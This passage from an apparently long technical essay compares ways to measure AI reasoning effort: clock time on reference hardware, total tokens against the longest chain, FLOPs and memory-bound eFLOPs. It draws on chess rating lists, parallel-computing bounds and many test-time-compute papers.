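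*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) shows that CCRL still used the 2013 processor as its reference in September 2026. In its table for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, an engine that uses a graphics card is listed with the card's name. "Lc0 0.32.1 RTX 5050", for example, shares fourth place, and its rating applies to the engine and the card together. The Swedish chess computer association, SSDF, avoids scaling by using a standard test machine. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019) lists an eight-core AMD processor as its latest platform, with a time limit of 40 moves in two hours and then 20 moves an hour.

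### Where a fixed machine helps

Hours are a reasonable basis for comparing programs if the programs run on the same machine or the clock is scaled well. The choice of reference machine matters little if faster hardware helps every program about equally. The CCRL tester thought that the great majority of engines that run on ordinary processors perform the same relative to their rivals at short and long time limits. This argument is weaker for programs that need different kinds of hardware. A participant in *CCRL Chess Engine Match Standards. How obsolete are they?* (2019) complained that Lc0, an engine designed for graphics cards, was the strongest on modern machines, and that CCRL could not show this because its reference processor dated from 2005.

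A comparison between engines and people depends on the choice of machine. If CCRL replaced its reference processor with one twice as fast, every engine could search more positions per scaled minute, while a human player would think no faster. The engines' ranking might hardly change, but they would play better against the human. Human thought gives no basis for choosing a 2013 Intel processor over a 2026 one, or an L4 over an H100. The rating scale does not help either, because an engine's rating depends on the pool of engines it has played. In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Kai Laskos proposed a direct test of five games, with a top grandmaster always playing White and draws counting as wins for the human. Such a match would compare a person with one engine on one machine, and the organisers would still have to choose the machine.

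Requiring entries to run on fixed machines also excludes the systems behind the best-known mathematics runs, because developers of closed models do not give Kaggle their weights. The AIMO contest launched in June 2026 is even more restrictive, allowing only three families of fully open models. Experts will grade the models' proofs for six olympiad-style problems (AIMO Prize, *Big news! We launched a new competition*, 2026). An organiser can set a deadline for closed systems, as IOAI does, but cannot control the hardware they run on.

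Their developers could still use the chess testers' method. If OpenAI or Google published how fast an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b runs on the machines used for a contest, outsiders could convert the contest hours into hours on a reference machine. The conversion would be rough, because models of different designs gain different amounts from the same chip. The number of threads would also remain unknown, and it accounts for a factor of about 10,000 in a run like the one on Navier–Stokes.

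## The case for tokens: total output or the longest chain

Token counts can be compared without specifying a reference machine. A chain of 180,000 tokens is the same length whether a chip takes an hour or four minutes to produce it, and time spent in a queue does not change the count. When Balachandran and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, rate limits held them to two or three calls a minute, and they could not finish the five runs they had planned on each of three large benchmarks. The clock time of those runs would have mostly reflected the rate limit, but their token counts were still comparable with those of models that had no such limit.

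Developers and their customers also already keep records in tokens. Providers charge by the million tokens, so they count the output of every commercial call. Experimenters usually limit thinking in tokens too. Balachandran and colleagues allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 up to 65,536 tokens per answer, and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking up to 32,768. Anyone with the same model can repeat a token-limited experiment on slower hardware, whereas a limit in minutes would cut the reasoning off at a different point on each machine.

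Some people who measure thinking in tokens count everything the system wrote, as a measure of effort. Others count only the longest chain, which measures how many steps of reasoning could build on one another. Invoices use the total, so a customer would pay the same for one chain of a million tokens as for a thousand chains of 1,000 tokens each, although the longest chain is a thousand times as long in the first case.

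### Effort and sequential depth

Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, count the output of every sequence generated during a run, including the ones that the system later discards. They treat this total as the computational load and measure clock time separately. For each problem, their system estimates the value of several ways of running the model and picks the best:

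U = a − λ_T · T − λ_L · L

Here a is the expected accuracy, T is the total number of tokens, L is the time in seconds, and the two weights λ express how much the user minds using tokens and waiting. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on a large collection of mathematics problems. With no penalty on tokens, the system could reach almost 50% accuracy at about 40 seconds per problem. As the penalties rose, it switched to less demanding methods and made fewer attempts.

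The formula needs both measures because two methods can write the same number of tokens but take different amounts of time. In best-of-N selection, the model can write all its attempts at the same time. In beam search, the model extends several partial solutions by one step, a scoring model ranks them, and only the best go on to the next round. Suppose two partial solutions survive two rounds. One grows by 100 tokens and then 300, the other by 300 and then 100. Each finished solution is 400 tokens long, but the longest chain is 600 tokens, because each round lasts until its longest extension is finished.

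In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) also report the number of tokens generated. They trained models to reason in segments of up to about 4,000 tokens. After each segment the model writes a summary, and the next segment starts with only the problem and that summary. One of the models averaged 20,160 tokens on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is more than one segment can hold, so the reported count must add up the segments, and presumably the summaries too.

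Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 44% accuracy on AIME 2024 with the method, compared with 33% when trained to reason in one piece. Averaged over three benchmarks, output rose from 5,990 tokens per problem to 6,750, while the time fell from 1.69 seconds to 1.43. The model therefore did 13% more thinking measured in tokens, but 15% less measured in time. Attention makes the later tokens of a long chain slower to produce, which would explain why more tokens took less time.

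However, a user would probably wait longer than those times suggest. Writing 6,750 tokens in 1.43 seconds means 4,700 tokens a second, which is implausibly fast for a single chain. The 1.43 seconds looks like a machine's running time divided among many problems it handled together. The token counts do not depend on how many problems shared the machine.

InftyThink generates its segments one after another, so its total output is also its longest chain. The two differ in *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains Qwen3-8B to divide up its own reasoning. When the model reaches parts of a solution that do not depend on each other, it writes a numbered outline of them. A controlling program then starts a thread for each item, waits for all the threads to finish, joins their text and lets the model continue in a single chain. The threads cannot see each other's work.

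Lian and colleagues measure "token latency", the length of the longest chain. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, splits into threads of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, and then writes 500 more, the total is 10,500 and the token latency is 5,500. Across six mathematics benchmarks, their system scored 71.9% with an average token latency of 13,200, while the same model trained to use one chain scored 72.2% with an average of 15,100. The speed-up depended on how well the problems divided. It was only 1.03 times on AIME 2025, but 1.53 times on Minerva Math, where many problems contain independent calculations.

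On AIME 2024, the single-chain model generated 19,400 tokens per problem. ThreadWeaver generated 21,100 in total, and its longest chain was 16,900 tokens. ThreadWeaver did 9% more thinking than the single-chain model if we count total tokens, but 13% less if we count only the longest chain.

The share of tokens that a system writes in parallel is a poor substitute for either count. During training, Lian and colleagues gave the model a bonus for correct answers based on this share:

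η = 1 − longest chain ÷ total tokens

A system can raise η just by writing more text in parallel. In one version of the training, the total reached 30,100 tokens and the longest chain 18,700, so η was 0.38. In the final version, η was 0.20, but the longest chain was shorter (16,900 tokens) and accuracy was higher (79.9% instead of 74.8%).

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, report both quantities. Their models predict, as they write each token, how likely the current attempt is to succeed and how many tokens it still needs. A program uses these predictions to start new attempts and drop unpromising ones. "Best-case latency" is the largest number of forward passes that any attempt makes in sequence, which would set the clock time if every attempt had its own hardware. They divide this and the total computation by the figures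 for one ordinary attempt, and then combine them:

cost = α × computation + (1 − α) × latency

The main comparison sets α to 0.1. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B scored 65.8% with this method at a cost of 1.43, and 53.1% with a majority vote among three attempts at a cost of 1.40. LFM2-350M, a much smaller model, scored 38.8% with the method at a cost of 1.49, and 26.9% with the majority vote at a cost of 1.70.

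With this α, latency makes up 90% of the weight, so systems with equal costs can do very different amounts of computation. A vote among three attempts takes about three times the computation of one attempt, which contributes 0.3 to its cost of 1.40. The remaining 1.10 comes from latency, so the longest of the three attempts was about 1.2 times the ordinary length. A system that did five times the computation of one attempt, but whose longest chain was about the ordinary length, would have almost the same cost. The comparison therefore shows an advantage for users who care mainly about time. Manvi and colleagues also found savings when they set α to 1, which counts only computation.

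### How much extra threads can shorten a run

Brent's theorem, a standard result in parallel computing, relates both token counts to elapsed time. Let W be the total number of tokens, S the length of the longest chain in tokens, and p the number of threads that can run at once. Let T be the elapsed time in token-steps, where one step is the time a thread takes to write one token.

Since p threads write at most p tokens per step, T is at least W/p. T is also at least S, because each token in the longest chain needs its own step.

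For the upper limit, suppose that no thread stays idle while a token is ready for it to write. All p threads can be busy for at most W/p steps before the tokens run out. If some thread is idle during a step, the others must be writing every token that is ready, including the next one in each of the longest remaining chains. The longest remaining chain therefore gets shorter by one token, which can happen at most S times. Together, these limits give:

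max(W/p, S) ≤ T ≤ W/p + S

The table applies this to a run with a million tokens in total, a longest chain of 50,000 tokens and a speed of 50 tokens a second in each thread.

| Threads | W/p, in steps | Shortest possible time | Longest time with no avoidable idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 5.6 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 | 100,000 | 33 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 20 | 50,000 | 17 minutes | 33 minutes |
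| 100 | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |

A single thread always has something to write, so it takes exactly W steps. The first nine extra threads save about five hours, while going from 100 threads to 1,000 saves at most about three minutes. However many threads it uses, this run can speed up by a factor of at most W/S, which is 20. Amdahl's law gives the same limit from the fraction of the work that must happen in sequence. If that fraction is 5%, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.05.

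Clock time therefore reveals little about the number of threads once there are many. The average output per agent doesn't give the length of the longest chain, S, either. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, the average of about 13 million tokens per agent is W/p, and S could have been smaller or larger.

The bound assumes that each thread keeps its speed however many others are running, and that results pass between threads instantly. Lian and colleagues tested how much of the theoretical gain ThreadWeaver achieves in practice, using 50 problems from the MATH500 benchmark. A single chain on one chip took 162 seconds on average, and ThreadWeaver on four chips took 142. This is a speed-up of 1.14 times, compared with 1.23 times in token latency on the full benchmark. They attribute the difference to system overhead. Running four chips for 142 seconds also uses 3.5 times as much chip time as running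 one for 162.

### Whether many short chains can replace a long one

The bound assumes that the task determines the length of the longest chain. But a developer who wants an answer sooner might try replacing one chain of a million tokens with a thousand parallel chains of 1,000 tokens each. Whether the answer would be as good depends partly on the problem.

Adding a million numbers is easy to divide among threads. Each thread adds a few of them, other threads add the subtotals, and the work finishes in a small number of rounds. Now suppose the task is to apply a scrambling function to a number, then apply it to the result, and so on a million times. If the function has no shortcut, extra threads do not help, because a thread cannot start halfway through without the result of the first 500,000 applications.

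Computer scientists generally believe that many problems of practical interest are like the second example, but nobody has proved it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies this idea to machine learning and argues that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making over time include such problems. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can carry out only a limited number of dependent operations. When the model writes a token and reads it back, the next pass can start from the result of the previous one. Lengthening the chain therefore allows more dependent operations, but adding another independent thread does not.

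Mirtaheri and colleagues (2025) show that, for certain problems about whether points in a network are connected, it can take exponentially many short chains to match one long chain. A maze illustrates how such a gap can arise. Suppose a corridor has 20 forks in a row, and every wrong turn reaches a dead end after ten steps. A long chain can go into each dead end and come back, which adds at most 400 steps. A chain too short to turn back has to guess right at all 20 forks, which has a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

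These arguments describe how the work grows as problems get larger, but a contest problem has a fixed size, and fairly short chains may be enough to solve it. The arguments also concern methods that have to carry out every step, and a model that remembers the right theorem may be able to skip a long calculation.

The comparison with short chains also assumes that the chains work independently. If one thread in the maze passed the next a list of dead ends, a group of short threads could find the way out, but their messages would link them into one long chain.

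Manvi and colleagues tested shorter chains directly. They compared an ordinary majority vote over three attempts, each up to about 32,000 tokens long, with a vote over four attempts that discarded any longer than 8,000. On AIME 2024, the second method reduced Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 53.1% to 25.1% and used slightly more compute. On GSM8K, a set of much easier word problems, accuracy hardly changed (91.2% and 91.6%). The extra attempt evidently could not make up for the missing length on hard problems. But the same limit did not lower LFM2-1.2B's accuracy on AIME 2024, which went from 49.6% to 51.3%, so the length needed depends on the model as well as the problem.

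How much of the earlier reasoning reaches the later tokens also matters. InftyThink passes only a summary from one segment of reasoning to the next. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on summaries of only the latest segment instead of all the reasoning so far, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 26% to 19%. Each segment still followed the one before, but the model had lost some of its earlier conclusions. The length of the longest chain is therefore an upper limit on how far the reasoning can build on itself, and the actual extent may be much smaller.

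There is also good evidence that independent attempts help. Balachandran and colleagues ran GPT-4o, an older model without training in long reasoning, up to 256 times on each AIME 2025 problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time they doubled the number of attempts. On the easier of two sets of travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a group of points, extra calls raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 42% to 95%, close to that of the reasoning model o1. They made little difference on the harder set.

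The same experiment also tested sequential attempts. After a wrong answer, another copy of the model, which had the correct answer but could not reveal it, criticized the attempt, and the model tried again. For GPT-4o, independent attempts worked better on AIME, while criticism and revision worked better on the easier routes. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is worse at spotting flaws in mathematical solutions than in short routes. If so, some of the later tokens lengthened the chain without improving the reasoning. The reasoning model o1 gained more from feedback than from independent attempts.

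Counting a problem as solved if any attempt is right overstates how well parallel methods perform, because it assumes a judge that always picks the right attempt. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four answer options per question, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. The best of five GPT-4o attempts scored 74.2% on it, only 3.5 points below the average single attempt by the best reasoning model. The comparison is more informative on 3SAT, where the model must find values for many variables that satisfy a list of conditions. There the best of five GPT-4o attempts scored 35.1%, against an average of 96.1% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

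Without a perfect judge, the system needs another way to recognise the correct attempt. Formal mathematics comes closest to having such a judge, because Lean can check each proof. A thousand threads are therefore more useful there than on a problem where the system can only choose an answer by vote.

### Differences between one token and another

Both counts assume that a token represents a similar amount of thinking in different systems, but models use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. A tokenizer that gives every digit its own token turns a 12-digit number into 12 tokens, while one that groups digits in threes produces four. Developers also replace their tokenizers. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported that the new tokenizer reduced a sample English text from 27 tokens to 24, and its Gujarati translation from 145 to 33. By token count, the same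 reasoning would therefore be 11% shorter in English and 77% shorter in Gujarati.

An outsider with the full text can correct for this by running it all through one tokenizer. The new counts make the amounts of text comparable, but they no longer give the number of steps each model took to write its text.

Differences in style, such as the fivefold gap between DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2025, are harder to correct. A single model's answers to the same question can also differ in length by thousands of tokens. Balachandran and colleagues found such variation even on questions a model answered correctly all five times. A single run is therefore a rough guide to how much thinking a problem takes.

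Extra tokens can also indicate difficulty rather than useful work. The reasoning models wrote more on GPQA's chemistry and biology questions than on its physics questions, and scored lower on them. Manvi and colleagues note that longer attempts are more often wrong. On the travelling-salesman problems, output stopped growing at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, while accuracy kept falling.

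Manvi and colleagues divide a run's tokens by the length of one ordinary attempt, which removes some of these differences. If a model usually writes 10,000 tokens on a problem and a run uses 80,000, the run amounts to eight attempts, whatever the tokenizer or the model's style. But finding the ordinary length requires running the model again, and it is unclear what an ordinary attempt would be for a problem like Navier–Stokes.

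Users often cannot see a model's reasoning. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports how many tokens the model used, so researchers can still count them. They have to trust this number, and they cannot convert it to another tokenizer without the text. The number is also only a total, so if a service runs several threads behind one request, researchers cannot tell from it how long the longest chain was. They would need a record of which thread waited for which, but services do not give customers one.

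Latent-reasoning models, which feed their internal states back in instead of writing out the steps, may produce no tokens while they think. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with several of these models. COCONUT, an early example, took six latent steps before it began to write the answer, but its thinking would measure zero in tokens.

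Manvi and colleagues' definition of latency would still work for COCONUT because it counts forward passes, and COCONUT makes one per step. But the result would be hard to compare with the length of a written chain. CoLaR, another model that You and colleagues tested, accepts an instruction such as "thinking speed = 5×", which compresses the reasoning into fewer steps. At that speed, six steps might replace 30 tokens.

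The distinction between total work and the longest chain also applies to these models. You and colleagues added random disturbances to the models' internal states so that repeated attempts would differ. With 16 attempts, a model of about one billion parameters found the right answer at least once on 64.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 44.5% for a single undisturbed attempt. Running the attempts side by side need not lengthen the longest chain, but the total number of steps is about 16 times as large.

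The models in these experiments were small, with at most four billion parameters. The best solved 22% of MATH500 problems in 16 attempts, far below the 91.4% that ThreadWeaver's 8-billion-parameter model scored with written reasoning. If developers of larger systems adopt the technique, their token counts will cover only the text the models still write, so they will also have to publish the number of passes before anyone can compare how long the models reason.

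## The case for floating-point operations

A latent-reasoning model can think without writing any tokens, but its chips still carry out billions of additions and multiplications on every pass through the network. FLOPs count these operations directly, so we can use them to compare systems that write very different amounts of text. Like a total token count, a FLOP count is summed over all threads.

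A FLOP count also treats a large model's token as more work than a small model's, which matters when one run uses both. In *SSR* (2025), a paper on solving mathematics problems with several threads, a model with 1.5 billion parameters drafts each step of a solution. QwQ-32B, with 32 billion, scores the step and rewrites it if the score is low. A token total would count both models' tokens equally, although *SSR* estimates that the larger model needs 21 to 24 times as many FLOPs per token.

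Some methods add thinking without adding text. In *Think-at-Hard* (2025), a model can pass a token through its network more than once before moving to the next. A second pass doubles the arithmetic with the weights and roughly triples the arithmetic for attention, but the token count stays the same. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) uses FLOPs to measure a similar design. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) studies networks that solve Sudokus, mazes and other puzzles through repeated passes. It records how often the network runs, measures the FLOPs of typical passes, and divides the total FLOPs, including those spent on failed attempts, by the number of puzzles.

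Developers also measure training in FLOPs, so the unit can cover a run that mixes thinking with training. AlphaProof spent part of its three days in 2024 training on variations of the olympiad problems, and a count of the tokens it wrote would leave out that training. According to *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025), training on a piece of text takes about three times as many FLOPs as a forward pass over it. Some researchers have also estimated the brain's computation in FLOPs.

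### Estimating the FLOPs in a chain

Each active parameter normally takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P active parameters needs about 2P FLOPs per token, not counting attention. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* lists the dimensions of Qwen3-1.7B, which can be used to check this estimate. Adding up the matrix multiplications gives 2.82 billion FLOPs for the model's 28 layers and 0.62 billion for the final step, which scores each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. The total, 3.44 billion, is almost exactly twice the model's 1.7 billion parameters.

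In a mixture-of-experts model, active parameters can be far fewer than total parameters because the layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) tests rules for ending a chain early on one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so it needs about 6 billion FLOPs per token rather than the 60 billion its total parameter count would imply.

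Attention adds computation that grows with the length of the text. In each layer, the model turns every token into a key, which is used to measure its relevance to later tokens, and a value, which carries its content. For each new token, the model also computes a query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a part of memory called the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token, and a chain of 100,000 tokens would need about 50,000 times as much arithmetic with the weights.

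If a layer has width d, meaning that it represents each token with d numbers, comparing a query with one key takes about 2d FLOPs. Adding the matching value to the average takes another 2d. With L layers and c tokens of context, the cost of one token is:

FLOPs per token ≈ 2P + 4Ldc

Strictly, d in the second term is the combined size of the attention heads, which are the parallel parts of each attention layer. In many models, this combined size equals the width.

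As a chain grows to n tokens, the context rises from almost nothing to n, with an average of n/2. The whole chain therefore costs:

FLOPs per chain ≈ 2Pn + 2Ldn²

This leaves out the prompt, which is short for most contest problems. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so a long prompt would add a lot.

QwQ-32B has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, according to the appendix of *SSR*. The weights account for 64 billion FLOPs per token, and attention adds 1.3 million for every token of context. Attention therefore takes as many FLOPs as the weights at a context of about 49,000 tokens, and the 100,000th token of a chain takes three times as many FLOPs as the first. The table applies the formula to 100,000 tokens, produced in one chain or in ten parallel chains. The last row shows the smaller model from *SSR*, which has 28 layers and a width of 1,536.

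| Run | FLOPs for weights | FLOPs for attention | Total FLOPs | Clock time at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, one chain of 100,000 tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 33 minutes |
| QwQ-32B, ten chains of 10,000 tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.7 × 10¹⁵ | 7.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, one chain of 100,000 tokens | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 33 minutes |

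The first two runs produce the same number of tokens, but the single chain takes 1.8 times as many FLOPs and ten times as long. Splitting the work into more chains reduces only the attention FLOPs, so it could never cut total FLOPs by much more than half. If the ten chains ran one after another, they would take 33 minutes but the same number of FLOPs. A FLOP count, like a token total, therefore doesn't measure how much of the work had to happen in sequence.

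The small model needs about 11 times fewer FLOPs than QwQ-32B for a chain of the same length, whereas the difference based on parameter counts alone would be a factor of 21. Attention accounts for about three quarters of the small model's FLOPs, so counting only parameters would seriously underestimate the compute small models use for long chains.

These figures apply to models in which every token attends to all the earlier ones. Some models use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of them. If the selection has a fixed size, the computation needed for attention grows in proportion to the length of the chain instead of its square.

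Published FLOP counts also follow different conventions. In the two papers on looped models and puzzles, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, but in some others the pair counts as one. The attention term in *SSR* is half the size of the one above. Counts from two papers can therefore differ by a factor of two for identical work. That is small compared with the differences between runs but large enough to distort a close comparison.

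### Why memory traffic often limits generation

A chip that can carry out 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second and read 8 terabytes a second from its memory could do all the arithmetic for QwQ-32B's long chain in 6.5 seconds. But generating the chain would take at least 16 minutes, because the chip would spend almost all of that time reading from memory.

At two bytes per parameter, the chip has to read 64 gigabytes of weights for every token, plus the stored keys and values. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the keys and values take up 8 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens in Qwen3-32B, a model of about the same size. At that rate, they would take up 25 gigabytes by the end of the chain. The chip would read about 7.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes in total, or a little over half a byte for each FLOP, although it could perform 250 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte.

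With the ten shorter chains in one batch, memory traffic falls by a factor of ten and the minimum time falls to 96 seconds, but FLOPs fall by a factor of only 1.8. In this example, clock time follows memory traffic much more closely than arithmetic.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) gives separate formulas for the two kinds of time. For T tokens generated on one chip, leaving out attention, they are:

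arithmetic time = 2PT ÷ F

time to read the weights = PbT ÷ (BM)

F is how many FLOPs the chip can do per second, M is how many bytes it can read per second, b is the bytes per parameter, and B is the number of chains that share each reading of the weights. The two times are equal when B = bF ÷ 2M, which is 250 chains for the chip above. P cancels out, so this number of chains is the same for a model of any size.

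Long chains can remain limited by memory even when the chip serves more than 250 of them, because the chip must read each chain's keys and values separately. At 32,000 tokens, reading a chain's keys and values takes about a millisecond per new token, while the arithmetic takes about a twentieth of a millisecond.

Sadhukhan and colleagues therefore propose equivalent FLOPs, or eFLOPs, which count the actual FLOPs plus those the chip could have performed while reading keys and values. They ignore the time spent reading weights because they assume that many chains share it. They estimate that once a chain passes 4,096 tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as many eFLOPs as the weights. The table shows the two as about equal because it leaves out memory traffic, which eFLOPs include. For the 100,000-token chain on the chip above, the same method gives a ratio of about 50.

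The choice of unit changed which model looked best on the AIME 2024 problems. With plain FLOPs, each size of Qwen3 model was the best choice over some range of budgets. With eFLOPs, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones even at accuracies below 40%, and only the 14- and 32-billion models were worth running for more than 10,000 tokens. eFLOPs are probably the better unit for a company deciding which model to run. However, the eFLOP count depends on how fast a chip reads memory, so the same chain has a different length in eFLOPs on different hardware. eFLOPs therefore lack one of the main advantages that FLOPs have over clock time.

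### Experiments that measured several units

A chip can do much more arithmetic per second when it processes many tokens in one pass. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to improve a model's answers while it is writing them. The model first drafts a complete answer. The program then adjusts the scores behind each token, step by step, to raise the rating that a reward model gives the answer. If this leads to a different next token, the model writes a new continuation from there and keeps it only if the reward model rates it higher. Each adjustment covers the whole text at once, so the chip does not have to read the weights again for every token.

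The experiment compared the method with best-of-8 selection on 83 contest problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and eight Nvidia H200 chips.

| Method | Time generating text | Time adjusting scores | Total time | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 136.1 seconds | none | 136.1 seconds | 9.54 × 10¹⁵ |
| ∇-Reasoner | 106.2 seconds | 45.9 seconds | 152.1 seconds | 2.46 × 10¹⁷ |

∇-Reasoner took 12% more time than best-of-8 and 26 times as many FLOPs. The paper also reports that it needed up to 40% fewer "model calls", a measure that counts one pass over a whole text the same as one pass for a single token. Whether ∇-Reasoner did more thinking than best-of-8 therefore depends on the measure. The extra arithmetic made little difference to the results. On problems from the same contest, an instruction-tuned model scored 56.8% with ∇-Reasoner and 55.9% with best-of-8.

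If the generation phase of ∇-Reasoner did arithmetic at the same rate as best-of-8, the adjustment phase did it about 75 times as fast on the same chips. The exact ratio is uncertain because the times come from an idealised replay of recorded runs, with all the problems processed together. The FLOP count for best-of-8 also looks more like an estimate than a measurement. Multiplying 83 problems by 8 answers, the maximum of 1,024 tokens per answer and 14 billion FLOPs per token gives 9.52 × 10¹⁵, almost the published number. Most answers were presumably shorter than the maximum, which would make the real difference in FLOPs larger.

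Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, held FLOPs equal and compared the times. In their method for answering questions about long documents, the model reads the document and then makes 32 small changes to the weights that produce its queries, instead of writing out its reasoning. Each change is based on a passage of 128 tokens. Qwen3-8B took the following times on a single Nvidia A100 chip, including the time to read the document.

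| Document length | Reading and a direct answer | With weight changes | With thinking tokens, at equal FLOPs | Number of thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 22.13 seconds | 42.61 seconds | 42.62 seconds | 1,229 |
| 32,000 tokens | 88.53 seconds | 109.01 seconds | 109.00 seconds | 307 |
| 128,000 tokens | 354.13 seconds | 374.61 seconds | 374.67 seconds | 77 |

The two methods took almost the same time at every length, and the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because at 128,000 tokens, reading the document takes about 95% of the time. The totals would be close even if one method took twice as long as the other after that. The match is also surprising, because changing the weights processes 128 tokens together and should use the chip much better than writing tokens one at a time.

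The timings are also more regular than one would expect from measurements. The weight changes take exactly 20.48 seconds at all three lengths, and every reported spread is about 4% of the average. Reading time grows in proportion to the length of the document, although attention should make it grow faster. Bansal and colleagues may have calculated some of these times from a cost model. The numbers of thinking tokens are also puzzling, since the paper's rule for matching FLOPs gives about 8,192 for a long document of any length. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that equal FLOPs take equal time.

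*SSR* reports fewer FLOPs taking more time, but its FLOP count leaves out the work QwQ-32B does when it reads the drafts to score them. By that count, its five-thread version used 80.5% of the FLOPs of a single QwQ-32B chain on LiveMathBench, a set of contest problems, but took 152 seconds instead of 108 on four Nvidia A800 chips. The paper attributes such gaps to inefficient use of the hardware. But if QwQ-32B rewrote about 20% of the steps, as the paper suggests, including the reading would raise the total to roughly four times that of the single chain. The time would then have risen much less than the FLOPs, as one would expect when the large model reads whole steps at once.

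Reading also complicates the results of *Share More, Search Less* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system runs 64 threads at once on eight Nvidia H800 chips, collects useful findings from them and adds these to every thread's input. When the threads shared findings from early on, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 1.43 million tokens per problem on one contest and took 449 seconds. When they began sharing much later, it produced 1.62 million tokens but took 436 seconds. Sharing takes time because the threads have to pause and read the new material. A FLOP count would include the reading but not the pauses, and a count of the tokens the threads write would include neither.

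### Undisclosed sizes, better methods and outside tools

The most serious practical objection is that outsiders cannot calculate the FLOPs of a closed model, because its developer usually does not publish the number of active parameters. The estimate for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run ranges from 2.6 × 10²² to 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs solely because that number is unknown. A token count is available for the run and does not require guessing the number of parameters.

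Knowing the hardware would help only a little. The number of chips, their top speed and the length of the run give an upper limit on the FLOPs, but the actual count can be far lower. In the ∇-Reasoner experiment, best-of-8 performed less than 2% of the arithmetic that the same chips could have done in that time, judging by their speed in the adjustment phase.

The problem mostly disappears when both runs in a comparison come from the same model. The number of parameters cancels out, so if the chains are short, twice as many tokens means about twice as many FLOPs. For long chains, an outsider would also need to know the number of layers, the width and whether the model uses sparse attention.

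A developer could publish the total FLOPs of a run without describing the model, but the total could still reveal the model's size. Anyone who also knew the number of tokens could roughly estimate the number of active parameters by dividing the FLOPs by twice the number of tokens. A developer that wants to keep the size secret could round the total to the nearest power of ten, which would still distinguish runs that differ by factors of thousands.

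Another objection is that a FLOP in 2026 can achieve more than one in 2024, because developers have found better ways to train and run models. Results also depend on the method, even with the same model and budget. On a test of long documents, Bansal and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model averaged 39.6% with weight changes and 33.5% with thinking tokens, although they counted both methods as using equal FLOPs. Two runs with equal FLOPs may therefore have very different chances of solving a problem.

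A better model gets more done per FLOP, but it also gets more done per hour and per token. A fixed unit is an advantage for measuring effort. If a 2026 system solves a problem with a tenth of the FLOPs that a 2024 system needed, the count shows how much the methods have improved. If researchers gave newer FLOPs more weight, the comparison would no longer show this improvement. But the number of FLOPs is not enough to predict whether a run will succeed. That also requires results from a similar model and method.

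FLOP counts also usually leave out the work of tools, such as the programs an agent runs or the checker that verifies a proof. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* estimated this work for a system that runs code between calls to a language model, and found it negligible compared with the model's arithmetic. This is plausible for most agents. A program that performs 10 billion operations does less arithmetic than QwQ-32B needs to write one token. Even if the agents in the Navier–Stokes run had kept 1,000 processor cores busy for all 88 hours, at 10 billion operations a second each, the cores would have performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of the lower estimate for the model.

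The omission matters more when a tool does much of the reasoning. AlphaGeometry 2 relies on a symbolic engine, and a proof checker such as Lean mainly manipulates symbols, which takes few floating-point operations. The FLOP count for hours of such work could therefore be close to zero. Developers of these systems could report the tools' processor time separately from the model's FLOPs.

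## The case for dollars

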